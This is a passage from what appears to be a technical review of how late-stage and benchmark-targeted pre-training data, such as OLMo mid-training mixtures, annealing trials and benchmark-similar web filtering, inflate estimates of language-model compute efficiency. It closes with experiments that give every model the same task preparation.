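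Comparing a model before and after annealing also captures the effects of extra tokens and a falling learning rate. The OLMo 2 developers separated these from the effect of new data by annealing the 7B model on 50 billion more tokens of its original pre-training mixture. This raised its average on a multiple-choice suite from 69.6% to 74.0%, and its MMLU score from 59.8% to 61.8%. Annealing on an early version of the special mixture, with better web text, instructions and mathematics, raised them to 75.7% and 63.1%. So about 70% of the gain on the suite and 60% of the gain on MMLU required no new kind of data. On a sample of GSM8K questions, however, the original mixture lowered the score from 28.5% to 27.0%, while the special mixture raised it to 46.5%.

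### How benchmarks choose the data

Developers often choose late-stage data by running small trial anneals. They train a pre-trained checkpoint on a candidate dataset mixed with about the same amount of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero over a few billion tokens, and then compare benchmark scores. Meta also used annealing to judge datasets for Llama 3. The OLMo 2 developers ran 19 such trials on mathematics data, which together used less compute than the 7B model's mid-training.

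In one trial, training on only 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised the GSM8K score from 28.5% to 63.5% and the MMLU score by 0.3 points. Two other trials used different versions of TinyGSM. The GSM8K score fell to 25% when the solutions were written as code, and rose to 65.5% when another model had rewritten them in ordinary language. The developers note that their pre-training data contained little code, so the model being trained may have been unable to learn much from the first version. The GSM8K scores come from 200 questions that the developers set aside for these comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 40-point gap between the two versions is too large to be noise.

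*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic version of the procedure, used for the next generation of models. A standard trial anneals a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compares the result with an anneal on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, the team considered 25 sources in 80 trials. Promising datasets then went into five rounds of full 100-billion-token runs. Between the first and last rounds, the average mathematics score rose from 47.4% to 57.1%, while the average for multiple-choice science questions rose from 64.3% to 65.3%.

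Developers can begin this selection by test score before mid-training, and it doesn't require test items in the data. Ettinger and colleagues also used small models to tune the proportions of web topics in the main pre-training data, judging each mixture by how well the models predicted text from a suite of tasks. The resulting mixture has a far higher proportion of science, mathematics and software text than the web does. When they tuned for question answering, mathematics or code alone, the mixture favoured that skill.

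Smaller projects do this too. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a model for European languages, describes trying several mixtures before settling on 30% high-quality data for the last tenth of training. *MergeMix* (2026) reduces the compute needed for the search by averaging the parameters of existing models instead of training a new model on every candidate mixture. If the method works as well as reported, developers will be able to fit their mixtures much more closely to a set of benchmarks.

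### OLMo 3

The OLMo 3 mid-training mixture has 100 billion tokens, or 1.7% of the 7B model's training up to that point. About 58% of it is synthetic. It includes mathematics, code, reasoning traces (long written-out solutions from other models), and forum discussions that a model turned into multiple-choice questions.

Some of the mathematics data is based on a benchmark. For TinyMATH, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write 100 new problems in the style of each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. In a trial anneal, this dataset raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and GSM8K by 13.9. The mathematics data from OLMo 2, much of it modelled on GSM8K, raised MATH by 10.4 points and GSM8K by 38.2. CraneMath, which consists of mathematical web pages rewritten by a model, isn't based on either test. It raised MATH by 18.5 points, the most of any dataset they kept, and GSM8K by 27.4.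 These gains don't give an exact ranking, because the trials used different amounts of data and all the gains are measured from the checkpoint before annealing. But they suggest that much of what looks like benchmark preparation is mathematics in a form that small models can learn from.

Choosing a mixture also involves large trade-offs. Ettinger and colleagues did two experimental runs, one without the mathematics, code and reasoning traces and the other without the question-and-answer and instruction data.

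- Without mathematics, code and reasoning traces, the model averaged 27.5% on mathematics and 78.1% on multiple-choice questions outside science.
- Without question-and-answer and instruction data, it averaged 60.8% and 69.6%.

The two runs used the same compute and differed only in their last 100 billion tokens. A researcher who required 50% in mathematics would count only the second model as efficient, while one who required 75% on the multiple-choice questions would count only the first. The final mixture scored 57.3% in mathematics and 77.4% on the multiple-choice questions, close to the better run on both.

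Over the whole stage, the 7B model's mathematics average rose from 23.5% to 59.8%, its code average from 19.8% to 31.9% and its MMLU score from 62.3% to 66.9%. Ettinger and colleagues had removed text that matched any part of their benchmarks, including the training sets. Most of the contamination they found was in existing datasets, especially Flan, an instruction collection they had also used for OLMo 2. They removed over 60,000 DROP training examples from Flan and similar sources, and the DROP score fell substantially. Such examples may explain part of OLMo 2's 20-point rise on that test. They also found a complete copy of GSM8K, but the model scored slightly better without it. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked questions being formatted differently from the test.

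Their filter does not remove newly written problems such as those in TinyMATH, so a claim that training data is "decontaminated" is weak evidence of how heavily the developer targeted the test.

### Other disclosed recipes

Hugging Face reports that the final pre-training stage of SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model, used 1.1 trillion tokens. Code rose from 15% of the data in the previous stage to 24%, and mathematics rose from 10% to 13%, with instruction and reasoning data added to the mathematics. According to the model card, Hugging Face then trained the model on another 140 billion tokens of reasoning data, a step it calls "midtraining" and counts as part of post-training.

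Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage of about 5 trillion tokens that followed more than 30 trillion tokens of general text. In this stage, the developers lowered the learning rate faster and increased the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, but the description gives no percentages. Studies of efficiency often include Qwen models, and researchers who want to correct for benchmark-targeted data have only this outline to use.

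To make pre-training data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia gave a large Qwen model passages on science and mathematics and prompted it to write a graduate-level question inspired by each one. The model then answered each question without seeing the passage. This produced 4.3 million worked answers, totaling 31.7 billion tokens. Another 8 billion tokens pair passages with short questions and answers.

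Microsoft's Phi models use textbook-style text for most of their training, so comparing training stages would miss much of the targeting. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Phi-2 scored 57.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, while Mistral-7B, a larger general-purpose model, scored 33.1%. But Phi-2 scored lower than Mistral on MMLU, HellaSwag and the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scores were 3.5% and 5.0%. The gap between its two mathematics results suggests that Phi-2 probably learned a fairly narrow skill. Hu and colleagues, whose own model competes with Phi-2, suggest that Phi-2's training data favours academic material. This may partly explain why regressions rate Microsoft as unusually efficient.

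Reports from 2026 show the same pattern. *IronLLM* (2026), on small models for robots and other devices, describes three stages of 4.2, 1.0 and 1.0 trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code in each successive stage. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), from the South Korean company Naver, introduces instruction data and written-out reasoning in the second of four pre-training stages and ends with an anneal on selected reasoning data. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens, with the learning rate falling only over the last 200 billion. Its developers process question-and-answer data for the pre-training corpus and have a model attempt the problems to gauge their difficulty.

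Developers can also reuse another developer's mixture. The chipmaker AMD mid-trained its Instella-MoE model on the OLMo 3 data, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). AMD made three versions, two of them with extra science or reasoning data, and averaged their parameters. It benefited from the OLMo trials without running them, and its model also took on any fit to the benchmarks that those trials had produced.

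| Model | Late stage | Share of training tokens | Reported mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM (2024) | about 100 billion tokens | about 10% | pre-training data plus instructions, school questions and programming exercises |
| OLMo 2 7B (2025) | 3 runs of 50 billion | 3.7% | web 47%, mathematics 21%, instructions 17%, papers and encyclopedias 13%, forum questions and answers 2% |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 1.1 trillion | about 10% | web 63%, code 24%, mathematics 13% (includes instruction and reasoning data) |
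| Qwen3 (2025) | about 5 trillion | about 14% | more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data |
| OLMo 3 7B (2025) | 100 billion | 1.7% | web and PDFs 32%, code 20%, mathematics 19%, questions and answers 14%, reasoning traces 8%, instructions 6% |
| MiniLingua (2025) | final tenth of training | 10% | web 70%, high-quality data 30% |
| IronLLM (2026) | 1.0 trillion | 16% | less web text, more mathematics, code and synthetic data |

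The shares leave out later stages that teach models to handle long documents. The categories also overlap, since a synthetic mathematics problem with a worked answer could count as mathematics, instruction or question-and-answer data.

### Whether targeted data has increased

The share of training spent on late stages has not clearly grown. MiniCPM's late stage took about 10% in 2024, and the more recent ones range from under 2% to 16%. Late stages have grown in absolute size because training runs have grown, and they contain kinds of data that earlier mixtures lacked, especially reasoning traces.

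The clearest comparison is between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, because the same institute documented both and Ettinger and colleagues scored them on the same tests. Mathematics makes up about a fifth of the mid-training mixture in each. On the log-odds scale, mid-training raised the average mathematics score of the 7B model by 1.59 in OLMo 2 and 1.58 in OLMo 3, and that of the 32B model by 0.86 and 0.90. These figures are rough, because they treat an average over several tests as a single score, but mid-training appears to have raised mathematics scores about as much in one generation as in the next. It would therefore not inflate the estimated rate of progress between them. The gain is much larger for the smaller models, however, so it would distort comparisons between sizes in both generations.

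Code rose from almost none of the OLMo 2 mixture to one-fifth of the OLMo 3 mixture. The gain in the code average during mid-training grew by about half, from 0.42 to 0.64 for the 7B models and from 0.30 to 0.44 for the 32B models. An estimate based on programming tests would include that increase in its rate of efficiency improvement.

Before mid-training, the 7B model's mathematics average was already higher in OLMo 3 (23.5%) than in OLMo 2 (12.7%). OLMo 3 had been trained on about 50% more tokens by then, but Ettinger and colleagues credit the improvement in science, mathematics and code largely to their emphasis on technical data in both pre-training and mid-training. They also report slightly worse results on general knowledge. As developers move technical and exam-like data into pre-training, a researcher who looks only at the final stage will underestimate how much benchmark targeting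 has grown.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists two earlier models from the same family, the first OLMo 7B and a revised version from April 2024, both trained with about 10²³ FLOP. The revised model scores 54.3% on MMLU, up from 28.3%, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, falls from 64.1% to 58.8%. The two models may differ in more than their data, and the first model's MMLU score is close to chance, so unfamiliarity with the format may again be partly responsible for it. An estimate based on MMLU would show a large efficiency gain between the two models, while one based on TriviaQA would show a loss.

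### What the reports leave out

Most reports don't include a control like OLMo 2's anneal on unchanged data, so their before-and-after scores can't separate the effect of the data from that of the rest of the stage. Training loss, which measures prediction error, can also mislead. *MiniLingua* attributes a sharp fall in loss at the end of training to the high-quality data, which is easier to predict, but Hu and colleagues saw a similar fall in small models when they lowered the learning rate.

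The effect of a late stage also differs widely between developers, so OLMo's results don't represent all of them. Ettinger and colleagues tested K2-V2, an open 70-billion-parameter model, before and after its later stages, which brought its training total from 12.3 to 15 trillion tokens. Its average mathematics score rose from 46.1% to 72.8%, while its MMLU score rose by 0.4 points. Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, gained 10 points in mathematics and almost 7 on MMLU over a similar number of extra tokens.

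The trend in disclosed mixtures may not match the trend in the field. The developers who publish full recipes are mostly nonprofits, universities and companies with small models, and they have reason to use targeted data heavily because they can't afford to compete on compute. Larger companies can pay for far more custom data, but outsiders can't tell how much of it goes into pre-training. Older reports are a poor baseline, since a developer in 2023 may have used instruction data without mentioning it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says that developers rarely state whether their pre-training includes such data. The Index developers released two versions of their 1.9-billion-parameter model, one with instruction data in the decay stage and one without. Most models in efficiency regressions have no such pair, so researchers have to estimate the amount of targeting from the scores.

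## Experiments that change only the late-stage data

An experimenter can produce two models that differ only in their late-stage data by training the same checkpoint twice on the same schedule, once with ordinary data and once with a special mixture. Testing both models on tasks that have little to do with the special mixture also indicates how much of the gain carries over to those tasks.

### Specialist data in the last fifth of training

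Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, ran an early comparison of this kind at the software company Databricks. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Their ordinary mixture was 71% web text, 22% code and 7% domain-specific data, meaning small, carefully processed collections such as Wikipedia. In one run, they returned to the checkpoint at 800 billion tokens and changed the mixture for the last 200 billion to 35% code, 35% domain-specific data and 30% well-filtered web text. The control used the ordinary mixture to the end.

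The special mixture raised the MMLU score from 35.7% to 42.6%, GSM8K from 14.7% to 23.0%, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 17.2% to 23.4%. Blakeney and colleagues also tested both models on 35 tasks in six categories. Scores improved in programming and symbolic problem solving, the categories closest to the added code and mathematics. Reading comprehension improved more than either, by 8.4 points, while commonsense reasoning rose by 4.2 points and world knowledge by 2.4. Only language understanding fell, by 1.4 points.

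They then varied how long the special mixture lasted, keeping the total at 1 trillion tokens.

| Share of training on the special mixture | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Average of the six categories | 35.4 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |

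A developer who looked only at GSM8K would choose the longest special stage, while one who looked only at MMLU would stop at 10%. Blakeney and colleagues recommend 10% to 20%. They infer from the falling average that using the special mixture throughout training would not produce a better general model, though they did not train a model that way.

### What the gain is worth in compute

To convert these gains into compute, the log-odds formula needs a slope. We can estimate one because Blakeney and colleagues also trained a model on half as many tokens. Doubling the tokens raised the GSM8K score from 10.2% to 14.7%, or by 0.42 in log-odds, which gives a slope of 1.40 for each tenfold increase in compute. The special mixture added another 0.55 in log-odds. Dividing 0.55 by 1.40 gives 0.39, so a developer with the ordinary mixture would need 10^0.39, or about 2.5, times the compute to reach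 the same GSM8K score.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the general part of the gain. The four categories other than programming and symbolic problem solving average 40.2% with half the tokens, 44.7% with all of them and 48.1% with the special mixture. On these tasks, the special mixture raises the average about as much as using 1.7 times the compute would. Dividing 2.5 by 1.7 gives an inflation factor of about 1.5 for GSM8K.

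The multiplier of 2.5 is fragile because it treats an average over many tasks as a single score and relies on one run of each kind. If the half-length model had scored one point higher or lower on GSM8K, the multiplier would be 3.3 or 2.0. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimate for MMLU-Pro, it would be 4.9. HumanEval gives no usable slope because the score fell slightly when the number of tokens doubled.

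The 1.7 may also overstate the general gain. In a further run, Blakeney and colleagues removed the mathematics sets from a special stage that lasted 10% of training. The GSM8K score dropped from 20.5% to 11.4%, below that of the control, and they conclude that these sets account for most of the model's mathematical ability. But reading comprehension also fell, from 43.4% to 26.5%, and MMLU fell from 43.2% to 29.7%, not far above guessing. It's hard to see why a model would need mathematics to answer questions about a passage, but the mathematics sets may also have trained it to answer questions in the form that tests use. If so, part of the improvement on apparently unrelated tasks also came from practice with that form.

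### Medical questions and unrelated articles

Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of question format directly in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens and whose learning rate had fallen to half its peak, then ran separate anneals of 2.1 to 75 billion tokens. In each anneal, 10% of the tokens came from the dataset under test and 90% from the ordinary mixture. The control, like OLMo 2's, was an anneal of the same length on the ordinary mixture alone.

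For medicine, one of their datasets consisted of web pages that a language model had rewritten in several styles, including questions and answers formatted like MMLU's. They measured the effect on MMLU's medical questions with both multiple-choice and cloze scoring. When they removed the MMLU-style questions from the dataset, the multiple-choice score fell below the control's, but the cloze score stayed above the control's.

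They also ran the reverse experiment, adding MMLU-style questions to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine. Training on these articles greatly improved the multiple-choice score on medical questions but made no visible difference to the cloze score, so the model had apparently learned no medicine. A researcher who tracked the compute needed to reach a given multiple-choice score would still have recorded a gain in efficiency.

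This experiment is the clearest case of a benchmark-specific gain in this group of studies. However, Ostapenko and colleagues ran most conditions only once and averaged this comparison over fairly short anneals of about 2 to 8 billion tokens. The base model already scored around 56% on the medical questions, so the effect is not limited to small models that haven't yet learned what the answer letters mean.

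Another dataset attached instruction tasks to medical web pages. Training on it did no better than the control under cloze scoring, but did as well as training on the rewritten pages under multiple-choice scoring. Ostapenko and colleagues conclude that instruction data of this kind mainly teaches format. This matters for mid-training because many of the mixtures developers have disclosed include instruction data.

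The results for mathematics were different. The team tested both TinyGSM (the synthetic word problems used in OLMo 2) and a version of it rewritten as dialogue. Scores on MMLU's mathematics questions improved mainly under cloze scoring, where practice with lettered options can't help. Both datasets also produced substantial gains on other mathematics tests that require the exact answer. The model was therefore learning more than how to choose a letter, though it could still have been learning the typical structure of GSM8K problems.

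### Web pages chosen to resemble benchmarks

Ordinary web pages can also serve as targeted data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, describes a way to select them by their similarity to benchmark questions. The method changes the data for all of pre-training, not just the last stage. The paper's advantage as evidence is that the researchers measured compute multipliers from their own fitted curves, so they didn't need a slope from another study.

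Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, has three steps:

1. They convert benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar content.
2. Every benchmark question ranks the pages by similarity, and each page receives the best rank that any question gives it.
3. They train a small classifier to recognise the top tenth of the pages, run it over the full web collection and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

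Contamination does not explain the results. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, and using the test questions instead made almost no difference (62.4% against 62.3% on average). Removing test text from the web pages also made almost no difference.

The researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and fitted curves of score against compute. They aimed BETR at ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and tested the models on the same ten. BETR had a compute multiplier of 4.7 relative to unfiltered web text. Relative to DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, it was 1.8 in one web collection and 2.5 in another.

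They also measured performance on 39 benchmarks that BETR had not targeted, using 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first of the two collections.

| Filter | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten common benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points over the existing filter but lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 2.1 points. The second collection showed the same reversal. Relative to DCLM-Baseline, the 1.8× gain on the ten benchmarks therefore looks entirely specific to them, and general capability seems to have declined.

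The comparison with unfiltered text is more favourable to data work. If BETR gives a 4.7× compute gain over unfiltered text and a 1.8× gain over DCLM-Baseline, then DCLM-Baseline's filter alone gives about 2.6×. When BETR targeted the 39 other benchmarks, it did about as well as DCLM-Baseline on the ten common ones without using any of their questions. So about 2.6× is available without explicit targeting, and the remaining 1.8× is about 38% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Targeting's true share may be larger, because DCLM-Baseline's developers chose their filter by repeatedly checking benchmark scores.

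Broad improvement depended on targeting many benchmarks. In one set of runs, the researchers added the 39 benchmarks to the target a few at a time. Scores on the ten common benchmarks barely changed with the first five targets, then rose steadily as the researchers added more. Targeting a single benchmark produced specialized models. On TriviaQA, a model whose data matched that benchmark scored 48.8%, while one whose data matched HellaSwag scored 15.6%. Both had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion tokens.

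The multiplier also depends heavily on the test. Compared with unfiltered text in the second collection, it was 10.4 for the easier ARC questions, 5.2 for MMLU and only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, as school science is, whereas the skill of resolving pronouns is spread through nearly all text. This one filter would therefore appear to produce almost six times as much progress in an efficiency estimate based on ARC as in one based on WinoGrande.

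These experiments cover only English text. They also stop before post-training, so part of the advantage could disappear by the time a developer releases a model.

### Why late data counts for more

In the Databricks runs, changing the data for the last 5% of training was enough to produce 60% of the largest gain on MMLU. Bergsma and colleagues explain this kind of disproportion through the arithmetic of the training algorithm. Most developers use an algorithm called AdamW. At each step it adds an update whose size depends on the learning rate, and it also shrinks every parameter slightly, a practice called weight decay. Every later step shrinks the earlier updates a little more. The weight of step i in the finished model is

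c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is the weight decay strength, and T is the last step. A step has a large effect if its learning rate was high and little shrinkage followed it.

In a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps, ηλ is 0.001 for the first 7,000 steps and 0.00001 for the rest. The last step has a weight of 0.00001, while the step just before the drop has a weight of about 0.00097, nearly 100 times as much. The 1,000 steps before the drop make up about 61% of the total weight but use only 10% of the compute, and the final 3,000 steps make up 3% of the weight. A developer who saved the best data for the end of this run would largely waste it.

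Bergsma and colleagues' training re-evaluation curve shows a finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the order it saw them. The curve is low where the model retained the batches well. Each update's weight doesn't fully determine the curve, because an early update suited the parameters as they were at the time and becomes less useful as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues account for this by multiplying a power of the weight by a power of the fraction of training completed. They fitted this formula on models with 111 million parameters, and it then predicted the shape of the curve in a model thirty times larger, with a correlation of about 0.98.

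To test whether low points are good places for special data, the researchers trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a mixture rich in code. Each of ten runs placed this mixture in a different tenth of training, and the researchers measured how well each finished model predicted similar text. They repeated the test with three learning-rate schedules, and each time the best position was at the low point of the curve. When the learning rate dropped suddenly after 70% of training, the best position was before the drop, even though the usual measure of prediction error improved fastest after it. When the rate declined steadily to zero, the low point came shortly before the end.

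They also tried this on a larger model, with 3.9 billion parameters, that had already been trained on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Placing the mathematics halfway through this extra stage worked better than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, as one would expect from changing the placement of 0.14% of the training data. Both experiments measured prediction error on code or mathematical text rather than benchmark scores, so they show when in training a model learns best from such data, but not how much the timing would change its GSM8K score.

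The state of the model matters as well as the state of the optimizer. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes runs that resumed from checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of training, with a tenth of the sampling shifted towards examples that a reference model had learned at a particular time. The most useful examples were those the model was about to learn, so later checkpoints benefited most from examples the reference model had learned later. At a given point, some other examples were no more useful than noise. If this also holds for competition mathematics, such problems would teach little to a model that cannot yet do arithmetic, which is another reason to save them for late in the run.

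Under either mechanism, a developer can raise a benchmark score by moving the same targeted data to a better place in the training schedule, with no new data or extra compute. The higher score would count as progress in an efficiency estimate, and it does reflect a real saving for the skill in the targeted data. However, the ordinary web text that moves to a less favourable position to make room loses some of its influence.

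### Small models and large ones

An experiment by Meta first suggested that targeted data loses its effect in large models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of Llama 3's annealing data, but separately tested the effect of adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores on held-out questions improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model's improvements were negligible. Meta concluded that its largest model reasons well enough not to need such data. In describing the test, Meta doesn't give the starting scores or specify whether the percentages are percentage points or relative gains, so the improvements can't be converted into an equivalent amount of compute.

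Bergsma and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on the model's abilities. Meta reports that the final anneal of the 405B model lasted 40 million tokens, in batches of 16 million. That is about three steps, and the learning rate had already fallen to 1% of its peak. By the formula above, a model of any size would retain almost nothing from those steps. However, Meta does not state how long the anneal in the GSM8K test was, and it used 40 *billion* tokens when it compared other datasets on the 8B model. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, so the 405B result is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

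The OLMo models provide better evidence because both sizes had mid-training stages of at least tens of billions of tokens. The gain in mathematics was about 1.6 in log-odds for the 7B models and 0.9 for the 32B models. These figures include the effect of the falling learning rate, but the smaller models gained more, as in Meta's results.

A smaller gain in score isn't necessarily worth less compute, though, because the slope may also be flatter for large models. If Mertens and colleagues' slopes of 1.10 for lower-compute models and 0.47 for higher-compute ones applied to the two OLMo sizes, the 7B gain would be worth about 27 times the compute and the 32B gain about 75 times. These figures are only illustrative, because the slopes come from a different benchmark. Still, the example shows that targeting can raise small models' scores by more points while distorting the estimates for large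 models just as much. Settling the matter would require measuring the gain and the slope on the same test at several model sizes.

The BETR experiments come closest to this. Up to 10²² FLOP, the method kept its lead over the existing filters at every scale. What changed was how strictly it paid to filter. With less than about 10²¹ FLOP, models did best on the top 3% of tokens. Around 10²² FLOP the best share was 10%, and beyond 10²³ the fitted curves favour 30%. The researchers summarise the trend as

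best share to keep (in %) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the training compute. Extended far beyond the data, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which happens to be close to the compute of Llama 3 405B. At that point the best filter would be no filter, and this kind of targeting would have nothing left to offer. The researchers caution that a different curve might fit better near 100%. They also found a much slower change when they kept the model's size fixed and increased only the tokens, as developers of small models often do. Supply imposes a limit too, since the top 10% of their second collection contains only 630 billion tokens, far fewer than a large model needs.

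So the benefit of narrow data probably shrinks with scale, but it would shrink most slowly for the small, heavily trained models that set records in catch-up estimates.

### Whether small trials can be trusted

All of these experiments compare datasets under a fixed training recipe, but a developer who adopts a new dataset would normally adjust the learning rate, batch size and length of the stage to suit it. If different settings can reverse the ranking of two datasets, a small trial may be a poor guide to which one would do better in a full training run, and the multiplier it yields may result from the settings rather than the data.

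Ostapenko and colleagues found such a reversal when they changed only the length of the anneal. The rewritten medical pages gave better results than pages a filter had selected from the web in short runs, but worse results in longer ones. The rewritten text was more repetitive, and the researchers suspect that the model soon learned all it could from it. In mathematics, TinyGSM tended to do better at small scale, while its dialogue version improved faster with more data. Anyone relying on a single trial of 2 billion tokens would have chosen the wrong dataset in both subjects.

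To address this, they run anneals of several lengths and fit a curve to each dataset's results instead of relying on one point. Within the range they tested, the shorter runs correctly predicted how the datasets ranked at the longest. This accounts for the length of the anneal but not the other settings. They did not vary the share of new data across datasets or the learning rate at the starting checkpoint, and they say the fitted curves might not hold at much larger scales.

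Bergsma and colleagues' results make the learning rate the more serious worry. A trial that puts the new data into a stretch with a very low rate will underrate it, as may have happened with Llama 3 405B. In their extra training of the 3.9B model, the highest of the three learning rates left the model worse than before, even with the mathematics in the best position. Someone who compared only the scores before and after would have blamed the data. The comparison with other runs at the same rate still favoured the mid-stage position. Their reply to the problem is that placement is predictable. The shape of the re-evaluation curve depends mainly on a single quantity, which they call the timescale:

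τ = B/(η λ D)

where B is the batch size, D is the total number of training tokens, and η and λ are the learning rate and weight decay as before. Runs with the same timescale and the same type of schedule have nearly the same curve, whether the experimenter changed the batch size, the learning rate or the weight decay. A small trial can therefore imitate a large run if the experimenter matches the timescale and, less importantly, the number of tokens per parameter. But they acknowledge that the height of the curve, as opposed to its shape, is a poor guide when comparing one configuration with another. Matching the timescale tells a developer where to put a dataset, and is much less help in deciding which of two datasets is better.

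The objection applies most to the multiplier of 2.5 from the Databricks runs, which comes from one model size and one recipe. It applies less to the BETR multipliers, because they come from dozens of models per dataset and the advantage persisted in a run with ten times the usual number of tokens. The medical experiment with Wikipedia articles hardly depends on the ranking of datasets, because it compares two ways of scoring the same trained models. No choice of learning rate explains why one score rose sharply while the other did not change.

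## Experiments that give every model the same task preparation

Outsiders can rarely measure the effect of a released model's targeted data by retraining the model without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead fine-tune every model on the same practice questions. This should help models already trained on many such questions much less than models trained on none. If newer models outscore older ones only because they were trained on more of these questions, their lead should disappear after the fine-tuning.

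### Newer and older models at equal compute

The researchers tested 56 base models (models without post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time begin to mention instruction data in pre-training and data mixtures chosen by benchmark score. The date is only a rough guide to how much task preparation a model has had. For example, the first OLMo 7B, from January 2024, counts as a newer model even though it scored close to chance on MMLU.

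To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + remainder

Here r is the score from random guessing and C is training compute. An older model's expected score stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises linearly with log C, with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.

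Newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. An older model that scores 50% on MMLU would need roughly 3.3 times the compute to gain seven points, assuming the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate for MMLU-Pro also applies to MMLU.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models. They used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks for multiple choice, and about 600,000 problems (200 million tokens) from two public collections for mathematics. They trained each model on the relevant set for three passes. Even the mathematics set adds only 0.03% to the training compute of a model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

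After this preparation, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. Many older models rose from chance by ten points or more, while newer models gained comparatively little.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024, and again in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. They also divided the base models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and giving every model the same preparation removed that lead too. The divisions by date and language overlap only partly, because several bilingual families predate November 2023, and Llama 3 and Gemma are newer models trained mainly on English.

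### Practice with the task or memorised questions

If training on practice data explains the gap, giving older models that training should reproduce it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a copy of each older model on one pass of the practice data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. That fits the explanation, because every copy had trained on the practice data and some of the newer models probably had not. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

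Another test used a classifier to predict from a model's compute and score whether the model was older or newer. On GSM8K it was right 73.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. After the older models were trained on 64,000 examples, its accuracy fell to 52.5%. On MMLU it fell from 64.6% to 52.2%, which is weaker evidence because the classifier could barely separate the groups before the extra training.

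Newer models might instead have memorised test questions that leaked into their training data. To test this, the researchers changed the format of the questions but kept their content. Under the usual cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in the MMLU format, newer models led by more than 11 points on both. When they switched MMLU itself to cloze scoring, the newer models' lead almost vanished.

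| Test and scoring | Size of the gap at equal compute (points) | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | |
| GSM8K, written answer | 19.1 | 0.5 |

None of the gaps below two points is statistically significant.

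The newer models did better on ARC questions only when they had to pick a letter, whereas memorising the answers should have helped them in either format. Leaked copies could help in one format alone, but ARC and HellaSwag usually circulate without lettered options, so leaks are unlikely to explain an advantage in the lettered format. Practice questions prepared for MMLU closed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, which also suggests that the older models had lacked a general skill at answering lettered multiple-choice questions.

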